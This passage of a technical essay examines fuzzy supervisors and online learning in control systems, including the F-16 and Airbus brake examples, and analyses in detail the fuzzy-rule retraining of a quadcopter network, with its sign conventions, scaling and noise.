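A simpler supervisor performed slightly better still. Its two expert rules selected a coarse rule table for the shoulder joint when the joint's position error was at least 20° and a fine one when the error was smaller. This design used 466 rules at a time instead of 1,150 and did not learn during operation. It handled the payload better than the earlier supervisor, probably because it acted on the position error rather than the commanded movement.

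The robot tests also raise doubts about how useful the learning layer's memory is. The rules could carry over what they had learned from one movement to the next, but resetting them to zero each time gave slightly better results. An engineer considering a learning layer should therefore first test a good set of fixed rules against the expected changes. The F-16 is a harder case because its surfaces can jam at many different angles and times.

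### What carries over to a neural network

The part that adapted in the F-16 was a fuzzy rule base, not a neural network. For one kind of network the difference is small. A radial basis function network consists of units that each respond most strongly near one particular input, and in one common form its output is

y = Σ bᵢRᵢ(x) / Σ Rᵢ(x)

where Rᵢ(x) is the response of unit i to the input x, and bᵢ is that unit's stored strength. Passino and Yurkovich point out that if the responses are membership functions and the strengths are rule outputs, this is exactly a fuzzy controller. The learning layer could then add p to the strengths of the active units in the same way as it does with rules.

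This works less neatly for a multilayer perceptron, the more familiar kind of network built from layers of weighted sums. Each weight usually affects the output in many states, so there is no small group of weights to correct separately. A designer could still train the network on the corrected action, but this might spoil its behaviour in other states.

The supervisor's methods carry over more easily, because most controllers that learn online have a learning rate, some measure of good performance and a way to pause learning. NASA's F-15 network, for example, used dead zones to pause learning. The numerical settings would need retuning, since a gain of 0.3 suited one rule base in one set of simulations. Even the rule about actuator limits would need new tests on a network, because training in other states could still change the actions the rule was meant to protect.

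### Supervisors for conventional aircraft controllers

A fuzzy supervisor can also be added to a controller that does not learn. *Expert Supervision of Conventional Control Systems* (Ewers, Bordeneuve-Guibé and colleagues, 1996) describes two examples from a joint project of the aircraft maker Aérospatiale and ENSICA, an engineering school in Toulouse. The paper defines a supervisor as an addition to an existing control system that may change the controller's parameters or target, or limit its command. It reserves the term "adaptive control" for systems whose built-in adjusting mechanism changes only the controller's parameters.

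In the first example, the supervisor changes the target slip of the anti-skid brakes on the Airbus A320 and A321. Slip is the relative difference between the aircraft's speed and the speed of the wheel's rim, so it is zero for a freely rolling wheel and 100% for a locked one. Grip peaks at a slip between about 5% and 20%, depending on the runway. Beyond that peak, more slip reduces grip, and the wheel quickly locks. The existing controller always used a target of 12%. On a runway where grip peaks at a lower slip, the wheel repeatedly locked and recovered, which lengthened the braking distance and wore the tyres.

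The supervisor reads the brake pressure, the wheel-speed error and the change in that error, and adjusts the target slip by four principles:

- If the wheel is locking, lower the target quickly.
- If braking is stable, raise the target slowly.
- If braking is stable and grip is low, raise the target quickly.
- Otherwise, leave the target alone.

In a simulated stop on a wet runway, the supervisor reduced the target to 5% after a wheel locked. Braking became stable, and the target rose slowly towards the point of greatest grip. Unlike the F-16 supervisor, this one needs no separate detector, because its rules act directly on the measurements. However, it can detect that the target is too high only after a wheel starts to lock.

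The second supervisor limits thrust on a cargo aircraft when the pilot breaks off a landing and applies full power. A full load can put the centre of gravity so high that the thrust pushes the nose up. The elevator, which the flight controller uses to hold the speed, may then reach its limit of about 15°. The aircraft becomes unstable if its nose rises more than about 20°. The supervisor compares the pitch angle, pitch rate and elevator command with those of a model aircraft that defines the safe limits. One of its 25 rules cuts thrust sharply when the pitch is well above the model's and still rising fast, even though the elevator is only at the model's limit.

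In a simulation with the centre of gravity as high and as far back as possible, the aircraft became unstable without the supervisor, while the supervisor kept the elevator from reaching its limit. The thrust limiter acts before an actuator runs out of movement, whereas the F-16 rule pauses learning only afterwards. But the pilot needs as much thrust as possible to climb away, so Ewers and colleagues wanted the limiter to reduce it as little as possible.

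The researchers tested both supervisors only in simulation and left open how to validate them. A mathematical proof would need a precise model of the aircraft and would restrict the form of the rules. They suggest instead limiting the supervisor's actions to a range within which engineers can validate the whole control system. This is fairly practical for the thrust limiter, whose output is a single number. It would be much harder for the F-16, because the rules below the supervisor keep changing after it switches to its new settings, and engineers would have to validate every controller the learning could produce.

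## A quadcopter network retrained in flight by fuzzy rules

In the F-16 study, the part that learned was a set of fuzzy rules. Andriy Sarabakha and Erdal Kayacan instead used a neural network to control a quadcopter in their 2019 paper, *Online Deep Learning for Improved Trajectory Tracking of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. The network first learned to imitate a PID controller, then kept training in flight on targets supplied by nine fuzzy rules. In tests on a real drone, the retrained network's average tracking error was 46–60% lower than the PID controller's.

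The algorithm Sarabakha and Kayacan print uses the fuzzy rules only to train the network, so a bad command reaches the drone unaltered. Their statement that the rules correct the network's action could wrongly suggest that the rules check every command.

### Copying a PID controller

For pre-training, the researchers flew a Parrot Bebop 2, a small commercial drone, with a PID controller alone. The drone followed circles and figures of eight at 1 m/s, in the horizontal plane and two vertical planes. They collected 100,000 samples for each of the three axes, which is about 17 minutes of flight if they logged one sample per command. Each sample paired the tracking error and its rate of change with the PID controller's command.

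Each axis has its own network, which takes six inputs (e and ė at the current sample and the two before it) and has two hidden layers of six neurons and a single output. Each network has 91 adjustable parameters, including biases. The three networks output a desired pitch angle, a desired roll angle and a desired vertical velocity. A conventional onboard controller converts these into thrust and turning moments, so the networks never control the rotors directly.

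The copy lacks the PID controller's integral term, the running sum of past error, because the network's inputs reach back only about 20 milliseconds. On a steady circle the network can partly make up for this, because the error rises and falls as a sine wave. For a sine wave of frequency ω, the running sum follows from the rate of change, apart from a constant:

∫e dt = −ė/ω²

A network trained on slow circles can therefore imitate the integral term by giving ė a different weight. At twice the speed the required adjustment is a quarter as large, and on a straight line the relation does not hold. This may be one reason the frozen copy later did nearly as well as the PID controller on the slow circle but much worse on other trajectories.

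### One cycle of online training

During the test flights, a motion-capture system measured the drone's position 240 times a second. A computer on the ground ran the networks and sent 100 commands a second over Wi-Fi. For each axis, the algorithm repeats four steps until landing.

1. It computes the tracking error e and its rate of change ė.
2. It converts them into a correction Δu, using a short formula in place of the nine fuzzy rules.
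3. It runs the network forward to get the command u.
4. It trains the network by backpropagation to answer the same error with u + Δu next time.

A drone that is too low and still sinking gets a large upward correction, while one that is too low but rising gets none. These corrections follow the paper's rule table, whose sign is the opposite of the formula's. The rules show only whether the current command should be larger or smaller, which is enough to build a training target.

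The self-organising controller of 1979 applied each correction to an action taken several samples earlier, the presumed cause of the present error. Sarabakha and Kayacan's algorithm applies it to the present action, so the network learns to respond more strongly to an error that persists, and the engineer does not need to know the plant's delay. But the same form of correction made the swings grow in the earlier thrust example, where each late correction went to a weight that had already changed. The drone's stability depends partly on how far each correction moves the weights. The formula includes an adaptation rate for this, but the paper does not give its value.

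### Why retraining can remove a lasting error

A calculation shows the advantage of training the network on the correction instead of adding the correction to the command. Suppose a parcel makes the drone sink at 0.1 m/s when the network commands it to hold its height, because the onboard controller does not fully compensate for the weight. The frozen network commands a climb of 0.5 m/s per metre of height error e, and the rules give a correction of Δu = 0.3·e when the error is steady. The drone stops sinking once the commanded climb reaches 0.1 m/s.

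| Use of the rules | Command | Final height error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5·e | 20 cm |
| Add Δu to the command | 0.5·e + 0.3·e | 12.5 cm |
| Train towards u + Δu | 0.5·e + b | 0 |

In the last row, b is the bias of the network's output neuron. In the simplest kind of training, each step changes b by a learning rate η times Δu, so that

b = η·ΣΔu.

The bias keeps growing while the drone is too low and stops growing when the error reaches zero, so it acts as the integral term that pre-training left out. The real system behaves in a more complicated way because it adjusts all the weights and chooses its steps with a quasi-Newton method, which estimates the curvature of the training loss. But its corrections accumulate in the weights in the same way.

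An added correction acts at once but disappears when the error does, so it always leaves some error. Retraining takes longer but can remove the error completely, so it is better for a drone that has to carry a parcel for several minutes, provided the drone stays in the air during retraining.

### The rules check the training but not the commands

The paper's description of the online phase is ambiguous. The text says the fuzzy system "corrects the action of DNN", the deep neural network. In the algorithm, however, u is the direct output of the network's forward pass, and Δu appears only in the training target. The caption of the matching block diagram also says that the fuzzy system trains the network. Because the algorithm is more precise than the text, the best reading is that the drone executes u, not u + Δu.

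The drone will therefore carry out any dangerous command the network gives. The rules can at most influence the next command, 10 milliseconds later, and only as far as one round of training changes the weights. They also react to the results of a command rather than the command itself, so they don't respond to a sudden order to descend at full speed until the drone has begun to leave its target height.

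An added correction would also be easier to bound. If Δu never exceeds 0.2 m/s, the command flown never differs from the network's by more than 0.2 m/s. When the same Δu is used as a training signal, it can keep changing the network for as long as the error lasts. The algorithm does not limit the total change, and it has no equivalent of the F-16 supervisor's rule that stops learning when an actuator reaches its limit. If the drone cannot follow a trajectory because it is already at its maximum permitted tilt, the algorithm will still train the network to give larger commands.

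The onboard controller provides some protection because it keeps stabilising the drone whatever angles the networks request. An engineer can also check the rule table before the flight by reading its nine entries and confirming that each pushes the command in a sensible direction. This constrains the direction of learning but not the size of the resulting commands.

Training on new samples can also make the network forget what it learned before. This problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, often occurs when neural networks learn one task after another. Shaheen, Hanif and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning for Real-World Autonomous Systems*, describe three kinds of remedy: replaying old samples, slowing changes to important weights, and adding new parts to the network. They list the quadcopter's strategy as "naive", and its algorithm uses none of the three. Once online training starts,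 the algorithm no longer uses the 100,000 samples from the PID controller.

The published algorithm trains the network at every sample on every trajectory, although Shaheen and colleagues also write that the network starts updating its weights whenever the trajectory is unseen. The algorithm has no trigger for this. Such a trigger would be useful because it would leave the network unchanged in familiar conditions.

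### Results of the flights

Sarabakha and Kayacan compared the PID controller, the frozen network and the retrained network on three trajectories: a slow circle (1 m radius, 1 m/s), a fast circle (1 m radius, 2 m/s) and a square (2 m sides, 1 m/s). Only the slow circle was part of the pre-training data. Each controller flew each trajectory five times.

| Trajectory | PID | Frozen network | Retrained network |
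|---|---|---|---|
| Slow circle | 0.241 m | 0.254 m | 0.097 m |
| Fast circle | 0.632 m | 0.833 m | 0.250 m |
| Square | 0.284 m | 0.431 m | 0.154 m |

These are mean absolute errors. The retrained network also had the lowest maximum error, and its errors varied about as much as the PID controller's. The paper's text reports improvements in "MSE", or mean squared error, of 60%, 61% and 46% over the PID controller and 62%, 70% and 64% over the frozen network. These percentages match the reductions in mean absolute error calculated from the table to within one percentage point. The label matters because if every error shrank by 60%, the mean squared error would fall by 84%.

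The frozen network's error was 5% higher than the PID controller's on the slow circle, 32% higher on the fast circle and 52% higher on the square. *A Survey of Offline and Online Learning-Based Algorithms for Multirotor UAVs* (2024) reports that this network performed no differently from the PID controller, which is roughly true only of the slow circle. Since the frozen network copied the PID controller so poorly on the other two trajectories, it is fairer to compare the retrained network with the PID controller.

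The PID controller's errors are large, at 24 cm on a circle of 1 m radius and 63 cm at the higher speed. Much of this may be lag, since the PID controller and the networks both respond only after an error arises and receive no information about the path ahead. If the drone flew each circle perfectly but late, these errors would correspond to delays of 0.24 and 0.32 seconds with the PID controller, and 0.10 and 0.13 seconds with the retrained network. Sarabakha and Kayacan report that the retrained network responded faster. If lag causes much of the error, a more aggressive PID controller, or one that also received the planned velocity, might have achieved part of the same gain. They describe their PID controller as well tuned but do not report its gains.

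The retrained network took an average of 5.4 milliseconds per cycle, compared with 16 microseconds for the frozen network and 8 for the PID controller. That is about 340 times as long as the frozen network took, but still fast enough for 100 commands a second. It left little room for a larger network, because the researchers estimate that training time grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons in each layer. Twelve neurons instead of six would therefore take about 16 times as long, or 86 milliseconds. Shaheen and colleagues also name high computation as the method's limitation. The computation comes from backpropagation, since the rules themselves reduce to one line of arithmetic.

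### What the flights leave open

Sarabakha and Kayacan describe the method as robust against changes in the drone's dynamics, but they flew the same drone with the same weight throughout and changed only the trajectory, so the flights did not test this robustness. The results are still useful because they show that a network can improve on the controller it copied and adjust to new trajectories. The researchers planned to try the method next on aerial transport, where the dynamics "change drastically". The onboard controller would then have to supply the extra thrust for a parcel, so the result would depend on that controller as well as on the network.

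They also left the proof of stability to future work. Sarabakha, Imanberdiyev and colleagues had earlier built a quadrotor controller that used a fuzzy neural network that learned online. They proved the stability of its two control laws with Lyapunov's method, which involves finding an energy-like quantity that keeps falling as the system runs, and tested the controllers in simulations and real-time experiments with changing wind. The 2019 system replaced that network with a deep one and had no comparable guarantee.

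The study also did not include another adaptive controller. The frozen network and the PID controller cannot change in flight, so the comparison shows that this kind of adaptation helped, but not that fuzzy rules were a good way to achieve it. Another useful test would have been to add Δu directly to the frozen network's command. If that had performed nearly as well as the retrained network, most of the benefit would have come from the rules, and the heavy computation needed for training in flight would have been hard to justify.

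### A deep fuzzy network for changing payloads

A follow-up paper, *Online Deep Fuzzy Learning for Control of Nonlinear Systems Using Expert Knowledge* (2020), addressed drift more directly. According to Shaheen and colleagues, Sarabakha and Kayacan designed this version to fly with different payloads and at different heights and speeds. It replaces the ordinary networks with three deep fuzzy neural networks, one per axis. Each combines a deep network with fuzzy logic and estimates an inverse model of the drone.

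The training follows the same two phases. The networks first learn from recorded flights under a conventional controller. A separate set of expert rules then supplies their training targets in flight. The system thus uses fuzzy logic both inside the networks, where training can change it, and in the expert's rules, which supervise the networks from outside.

Shaheen and colleagues report faster responses and smaller tracking errors, but give no figures for particular payloads. Their account doesn't mention a stability proof, although one was promised in 2019. They again write that the fuzzy system corrects the network's action, but they also say that the rules supply the labels for online learning. If the second description is right, the newer system has the same weakness as a check on the network, because the network's command reaches the drone before the correction has any effect.

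Other fuzzy controllers for drones omit the separate table. *Real-time adaptive intelligent control system for quadcopter unmanned aerial vehicles*, by Muthusamy, Garratt and colleagues, proposes a simplified fuzzy neural network that adapts to uncertain payloads without a model of the drone. Its designers still had to choose the range of each fuzzy layer from expert knowledge or by trial and error. *Aerial manipulation of long objects using adaptive neuro-fuzzy controller under battery variability* describes a later version that takes e and ė as inputs and adds or deletes these layers while it runs. This spares designers the tedious work of choosing the ranges, but it also removes the fixed rules that an engineer could have inspected before the flight.

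### Later drones find their training signal elsewhere

More recent flight tests make the 2019 results look modest and weaken the case for using fuzzy rules to supply training targets. In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control*, the study with a payload of 35% of the drone's mass, the network predicts the drone's motion instead of commanding it. Sensors measure the actual motion a moment later, and that measurement serves as the training target. A predictive controller uses the updated network to choose commands, so no expert has to judge whether the last command was too large or too small.

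That network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, compared with six neurons per layer in Sarabakha and Kayacan's, yet it updates on the drone's own processor. The method keeps the pre-trained weights fixed and adjusts only a small matrix in each layer, which starts at zero. Resetting these matrices to zero restores the pre-trained model exactly, which could serve as a simple fallback if online training goes wrong. The 2019 algorithm does not include such a fallback.

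A learned model can also train the controller itself. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a simple physical model of the drone and a control network pre-trained on it. During flight, a second network learns the difference between the model's predictions and the measured motion. The computer then simulates many short flights with the improved model, each starting from a recently measured state, and adjusts the control network to increase its reward. The simulated flights are short because small model errors add up, and a controller can learn to exploit them.

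In about 100 seconds of flight, the drone's peak speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s. In an inspection task with strong wind, two minutes of training cut the completion time by 42% while the tracking error stayed low. Ren and colleagues also paid more attention to the risks of learning in flight. Their system raises the speed of the desired trajectory only as the controller becomes able to follow it, adds a steep penalty near the safety limits, and uses a separate low-level controller to cap how fast the drone can rotate. The 2019 rules limit neither the difficulty of the task nor the drone's rate of rotation.

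*Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) compares the root-mean-square position error of a Crazyflie flown with a policy that kept adapting against the errors of several benchmark methods. The 2019 study lacks a comparison of this kind.

| Condition | Adapting policy | Best benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | 6.41 cm | 7.12 cm |
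| Wind between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s | 8.80 cm | 9.39 cm |
| Suspended 6 g payload, 20% of the drone's mass | 6.68 cm | 7.20 cm |

The advantage over the best benchmark is 6–10%, much smaller than the 2019 gains over a PID controller or a frozen network. The two studies used different drones, trajectories and error measures, so their errors cannot be compared directly, but the difference suggests that results can depend heavily on which controller is used for comparison. The researchers also used a small step size on the real drone to avoid aggressive updates from noisy measurements. Training on fuzzy corrections requires a similar choice, because noise in the position measurements is amplified in ė and then enters the training target.

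Fuzzy rules still have some practical advantages over these methods. They need neither a model of the drone nor data to learn one from, and they can give a sensible direction for the correction from the first sample after a change. Nine rules are also easier for an engineer to understand than a second neural network. These advantages matter most for plants that are hard to simulate well, and less for quadcopters, which are now among the easier machines to simulate.

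Frozen networks that adapt through memory also compete with retraining in flight. Eschmann and colleagues further tested the policy trained on a thousand simulated quadrotors by resting a tool on top of a drone in flight, and the policy adjusted without any lasting loss of height. It also flew a drone with four different propellers, a combination it had not encountered in training. The policy in *MAVEN* kept flying fast when the experimenters fitted a propeller that reduced the thrust of any one rotor. The estimator that Saj and colleagues added to their Crazyflie policy inferred the extra mass to within about 3–7% soon after take-off.

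The weights of these networks stay fixed during flight. This makes them easier to test than Sarabakha and Kayacan's network, because the network that engineers examine before take-off is the same one that controls the drone for the whole flight.

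## How to design and check a table of correction rules

The rules that retrained the quadcopter's network fit into a grid of nine cells, so an engineer can check them by hand. This is worth doing because the formula that replaced the grid in flight makes every correction in the opposite direction. The cells also determine how quickly an error should disappear, though this is hard to tell from the words in them.

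### Nine rules for one axis

*Online Deep Learning for Improved Trajectory Tracking of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* prints a single table, which each of the three axes uses separately.

| Error e | ė negative | ė zero | ė positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Big decrease | Small decrease | No change |
| Zero | Big decrease | No change | Big increase |
| Positive | No change | Small increase | Big increase |

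The table is easiest to follow for height. A positive e means the drone is too low. If the target stays still, a positive ė means the drone is sinking. Increasing the network's output makes the drone climb faster.

The bottom row covers a drone that is too low. If it is still sinking, the error is growing and the command needs a big increase. If it is hovering, the error is steady, and a small increase is enough to start it moving. If it is already climbing, the error is shrinking and a further increase might carry it past the target.

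The middle row covers a drone at its target height. If the drone is sinking, it will be too low a moment later, so the table gives a big increase before the error appears. If it is rising, the table gives a big decrease. The top row, for a drone that is too high, mirrors the bottom row.

The small corrections for a steady error are a design choice. *Lecture 2* of a course at Delft (Kober and Babuška, 2018) contains a standard nine-rule table for a fuzzy controller that acts on e and ė, with the same pattern except that a steady error gets the full output. The quadcopter's table therefore puts more weight on movement than on position, which makes its corrections more cautious near the target.

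### What the formula computes between the cells

Evaluating fuzzy sets at every sample takes time, so Sarabakha and Kayacan replaced the table with one line:

Δu = −α(½e + ė − ½|e|ė)

The adaptation rate α sets the overall size of the corrections. Leave the minus sign aside for now, and scale both inputs so that −1, 0 and 1 stand for "negative", "zero" and "positive". The expression in brackets then has these values:

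| e | ė = −1 | ė = 0 | ė = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −½ | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

If a big correction is α and a small one is ½α, the formula gives the right size in all nine cells.

It also interpolates between them exactly as a simple fuzzy system would. Let "zero" be a triangle with degree 1 at 0 and degree 0 at −1 and 1. Let "positive" rise from degree 0 at 0 to degree 1 at 1, with "negative" as its mirror image. The degree to which a rule applies is the product of its two input degrees, and each rule outputs a single number. At e = 0.5 and ė = −0.2, four rules apply.

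| Rule | Degree | Output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| e positive, ė zero | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | ½ | 0.2 |
| e positive, ė negative | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| e zero, ė zero | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| e zero, ė negative | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |

The degrees add up to 1, so the weighted mean is the sum of the contributions, 0.1. The formula gives 0.25 − 0.2 + 0.05, which is also 0.1, so the correction has a size of 0.1α.

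The agreement holds everywhere in the range. For a positive e and a negative ė, the weighted mean is

½e(1 + ė) + (1 − e)ė = ½e + ė − ½eė,

and the other three combinations of signs give the same expression with |e| in the last term. Jantzen (1998), in *Tuning Of Fuzzy PID Controllers*, lists the conditions that make a fuzzy controller this simple: triangular sets that cross at degree 0.5, multiplication for "and", a rule for every combination of words, single-valued outputs and a weighted mean. If each output is also the sum of the two input values, the whole controller reduces to adding its inputs, and it behaves like a PID controller without the integral term.

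The result depends on multiplying the two degrees. Many fuzzy controllers use the smaller degree instead. The four rules above would then apply to degrees of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, and the weighted mean would be 0.05 / 1.4, or about 0.036. That is roughly a third of the value the formula gives for the same table and triangles. Sarabakha and Kayacan call their rules a Mamdani system, which usually takes the smaller degree, so the formula may only approximate the system they first had in mind.

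A rearrangement shows what the third term does:

½e + (1 − ½|e|)ė

ė has its full weight at the target but only half at the edge of the range, so the corrections damp the motion less when the drone is far from the target.

### Which way to push

For a drone that is too low and sinking, the table gives a big increase, but the formula gives −α, a big decrease. The table and the formula have opposite signs in all six cells that contain a correction.

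The paper's prose agrees with the formula, since it gives a positive and growing error as a reason to reduce the control signal significantly. This would make sense if the error were the actual output minus the desired one, but the paper's definition and algorithm both use desired minus actual. The formula and the prose therefore probably come from a different sign convention.

Changing one sign does not solve the problem, because the three axes respond differently. In the paper's flight model, T is the thrust, m the mass, θ the pitch angle and φ the roll angle. At zero yaw, when the drone's nose points along the x-axis, the horizontal accelerations are

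along x: (T/m)·cos φ·sin θ

along y: −(T/m)·sin φ

A positive pitch angle accelerates the drone towards +x, but a positive roll angle accelerates it towards −y, so if the drone is short of its target on the y-axis, it needs less roll.

| Axis | Network's output | Effect of a larger output | Which has the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Pitch angle | Accelerates towards +x | Table |
| y | Roll angle | Accelerates towards −y | Formula |
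| z | Vertical velocity | Moves upwards | Table |

Copying the printed formula to all three axes would give the wrong sign on two of them, and copying the table would give the wrong sign on one. The software used in the flights presumably had the right sign on each axis, since retraining reduced the errors.

Even these signs are right for only one heading. After a quarter turn, pitch moves the drone along y instead of x. After a half turn, both horizontal signs reverse. The drone must therefore keep its heading, or the software must convert the position errors into the drone's own axes before it computes a correction.

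The damage from a wrong sign depends on how the controller uses the correction. In the earlier parcel example, adding the correction of 0.3·e to the frozen network's command of 0.5·e left the drone 12.5 cm too low. With the wrong sign, the command becomes 0.5·e − 0.3·e. The drone still settles, but 50 cm too low, which is worse than with no rules.

Retraining with the wrong sign is more dangerous. Suppose training changes the network's bias by 0.06 m/s every second for each metre of error. With the right sign, the error obeys

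ë + 0.5·ė + 0.06·e = 0,

and it dies out within about half a minute. With the wrong sign, the last term becomes −0.06·e. One part of the solution then grows as exp(0.1·t), so the error eventually doubles every seven seconds. The network learns to fly away from the target, and each correction looks as small and reasonable as before.

A plant can also reverse its response during operation. With the anti-skid brakes described earlier, a rule that raises the slip when braking is weak would weaken it further once the wheel is past its peak grip. The rule table does not show which side of the peak the wheel is on, so the engineer has to add a measurement that does or keep the plant away from the reversal.

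Some correct tables have the opposite signs throughout. In Passino and Yurkovich's 25-rule table for balancing a pendulum on a cart, a large positive error that is still growing leads to a large negative force. A positive error means that the pendulum leans to the left. The cart has to move left to get back under it, so the Delft table would drive the cart the wrong way.

### How fast an error should shrink

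The formula gives no correction when the expression in brackets is zero, which happens when

ė = −e / (2 − |e|).

This curve gives the rate of return at which the table applies no correction. When the drone is too low, it gets an upward correction if it climbs more slowly than this rate and a downward one if it climbs faster. At e = 0.5 the rate is −0.33, so the drone in the earlier example, with ė = −0.2, was climbing a little too slowly and got a small upward correction. At ė = −0.5 it would have got a downward correction of 0.125α.

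The "no change" cells therefore apply exactly only at the corners of the grid. A drone that is slightly too low and climbing quickly gets a braking correction before it reaches the target, whereas the 1979 table applied no correction to any fast return from below.

An error that followed the curve from e₀ to e would take a time of

t = 2·ln(e₀/e) − (e₀ − e).

The error shrinks fastest at first and more slowly near the target. In scaled units of time, it would take 0.89 to fall from 1 to 0.5, another 1.14 to reach 0.25 and another 1.26 to reach 0.125. Close to the target, the curve nearly follows ė = −e/2, an exponential decay with a time constant of 2.

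The scaling converts these numbers into seconds. If an error of E metres and a rate of V metres per second each count as 1, the unit of time is E/V seconds. Sarabakha and Kayacan's algorithm includes no scaling step for the rules, so if the software followed it literally, both E and V were 1 and the time constant near the target was two seconds. A drone 10 cm too low should then climb at about 5 cm/s, and if it climbs at 10 cm/s, the rules correct it downward. This seems slow for a quadcopter. The corrections only train the network, so the drone does not have to follow the curve exactly, but they will keep pushing the network's behaviour towards it.

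A designer who wants a quicker return can enlarge the corrections for a steady error. In the standard Delft table, those two entries are twice as large, at full output, and the other seven cells contain the same words. With the same triangles and multiplication, its curve of no correction is ė = −e, so the time constant near the target is 1 instead of 2.

### Scaling factors and the size of the correction

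With scaling included, and with the table's sign, the correction near the target is approximately

Δu = α(e/(2E) + ė/V).

The designer chooses E, V and the adaptation rate α. E is the largest error that the rules need to distinguish. V is 2E/τ, where τ is the desired time constant. α is the largest correction that the rules can give, as long as the inputs stay within range.

For a drone's height, with E = 0.5 m and a time constant of one second, V is 1 m/s. If the largest acceptable correction is 0.2 m/s, a drone hovering 25 cm too low gets a correction of 5 cm/s. If it is instead climbing at 20 cm/s at that height, the correction drops to 2 cm/s, the 0.1α from the worked example.

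In *Tuning-Rules for Fuzzy Controllers*, Jantzen (1990) recommends scaling each input so that its largest expected value just reaches the edge of the table, and scaling the output to stay within the plant's operating limits. If the range is too narrow, the inputs are often at the edge, where the rules respond the same way to a large error and a very large one. In a later simulation, Jantzen multiplied the scaling factor for the error by four and adjusted the others so that the equivalent PID gains stayed the same. The error reached the edge early in the response, and the controller became slower and overshot more.

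A range that is too wide causes a different problem in tables that do not interpolate. Suppose the designer divides errors from −0.5 m to 0.5 m into 13 levels 8.3 cm apart, as many early controllers used 13 levels. The controller then rounds any error below 4.2 cm to zero. Within this dead band, the drone can drift around its target without a correction from the error input. Jantzen suggests a larger scaling factor, a finer table or interpolation. The quadcopter's formula interpolates, so it has no dead band of this kind.

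Changing a scaling factor has the same effect as redefining words such as "large" in the rules. When Passino and Yurkovich divided the factor for ė by ten in a simulation of the pendulum, the membership functions for ė became ten times as wide, so a "large" rate now meant one ten times as large. The pendulum returned to the upright position much faster, and the force on the cart was smoother. Doubling the factor for e then made the return even faster.

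Tuning rules borrowed from ordinary control engineering reduce the guesswork. Jantzen's students needed an hour or more to tune a fuzzy controller for a laboratory water tank by trial and error, but 10 to 15 minutes with rules derived from those for PID controllers.

The adaptation rate α is harder to choose when the corrections train a network. In plain gradient descent, the weights move by an amount proportional to α times the learning rate, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the training unchanged. A value of α that worked with one training method is therefore not a safe starting point for another. A sensible approach is to start with a small value in simulation, raise it until oscillations appear, and then reduce it. Because α limits only single corrections, the designer also needs to limit how far training may move the network's commands in total.

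### Why the inputs need limits

Outside the range from −1 to 1, the quadcopter's formula stops behaving like the table. The weight on ė is 1 − ½|e|, which reaches zero at an error of 2 and is negative beyond it. In unscaled units, a drone that is 3 m too low and sinking at 3 m/s gets

½·3 + 3 − ½·3·3 = 0,

no correction at all. If it were climbing at 1 m/s instead, it would get a stronger upward correction than if it were hovering.

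A real set of fuzzy rules avoids this because its outermost membership functions stay at degree 1 beyond the edge, so anything larger than "positive" still counts as fully positive. To get the same behaviour from the formula, the software has to replace any input above 1 with 1 and any input below −1 with −1. This also keeps the correction between −α and α, since the expression in brackets is largest at the corners and edges of the grid.

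The published algorithm includes no such limit. The retrained network's mean errors were 25 cm or less, so the flights probably stayed well inside the range. But a supervisor should also work after a gust or a collision, when the error may be much larger than in the test flights.

### Noise in the rate of change

Computing ė magnifies the errors that all position sensors make. Suppose the software calculates the drone's speed from successive position readings taken 10 milliseconds apart. If noise changes the difference between two readings by 1 mm, the calculated speed is wrong by 0.1 m/s. With the scaling from the height example, this changes the correction by 0.1α, as much as a steady error of 10 cm would.

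Comparing positions 50 milliseconds apart reduces the same error to 0.02 m/s, but the computed speed is then about 25 milliseconds old. Too much smoothing makes corrections arrive late again. Jantzen advises keeping the scaling factor for ė as small as the required damping allows, and adding a filter if the control signal still fluctuates too much. Limiting the input to the range from −1 to 1 reduces the effect of isolated spikes.

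A sudden change in the target has a similar effect. At the corner of a square path flown at 1 m/s, the desired velocity on one axis jumps from 1 m/s to zero. The drone cannot stop instantly, so ė jumps by 1 m/s and the rules may give the largest possible correction, even if the drone is flying as well as it can. Engineers call this a derivative kick. Jantzen's usual remedy is to use the output's rate of change instead of the error's. This suits a drone holding its position, but it would damp the intended motion of a drone following a path, so rounding off the corners is a better solution there.

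### Choosing inputs and counting rules

Passino and Yurkovich advise trying an ordinary PID controller first. If it works, they write, "do not even try a fuzzy controller." Otherwise, they suggest starting with the fewest inputs, words and rules that could do the job. They also warn that no rule table can make up for missing information. For a parcel drone, a load sensor might be more useful than any number of extra rules about the error.

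Every extra input multiplies the number of rules. With three words per input, n inputs need 3ⁿ rules to cover every combination.

| Inputs | Rules with 3 words each | Rules with 5 words each | Rules with 7 words each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 25 | 49 |
| 3 | 27 | 125 | 343 |
| 4 | 81 | 625 | 2,401 |
| 6 | 729 | 15,625 | 117,649 |

A computer can easily handle this many rules. With overlapping triangles, at most two words per input apply at once, so even with six inputs no more than 64 rules are active at any moment. An expert, however, can think carefully about nine rules but not about 729.

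Arranging the rules in stages can reduce their number. Kober and Babuška give an example with four inputs and five words for each. Two tables take two inputs each, and a third combines their outputs, so 75 rules replace 625. They used this approach to predict the production rate of a machine that cuts trenches in rock, for which they had only 15 measurements. Staging works well only if each intermediate output captures everything that matters about its two inputs.

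The quadcopter design avoids this growth by using a separate table for each axis. A single table with e and ė for all three axes would have six inputs and 729 rules. Three separate tables have 27 rules in total, and the expert writes only nine because the tables are identical. The drawback is that no rule can refer to two axes at once. When the drone tilts by 30° to move sideways, its vertical thrust drops by 13%, and the rules for height can respond only after the drone has begun to sink. The onboard controller may compensate for much of this, but another plant might not have such a controller.

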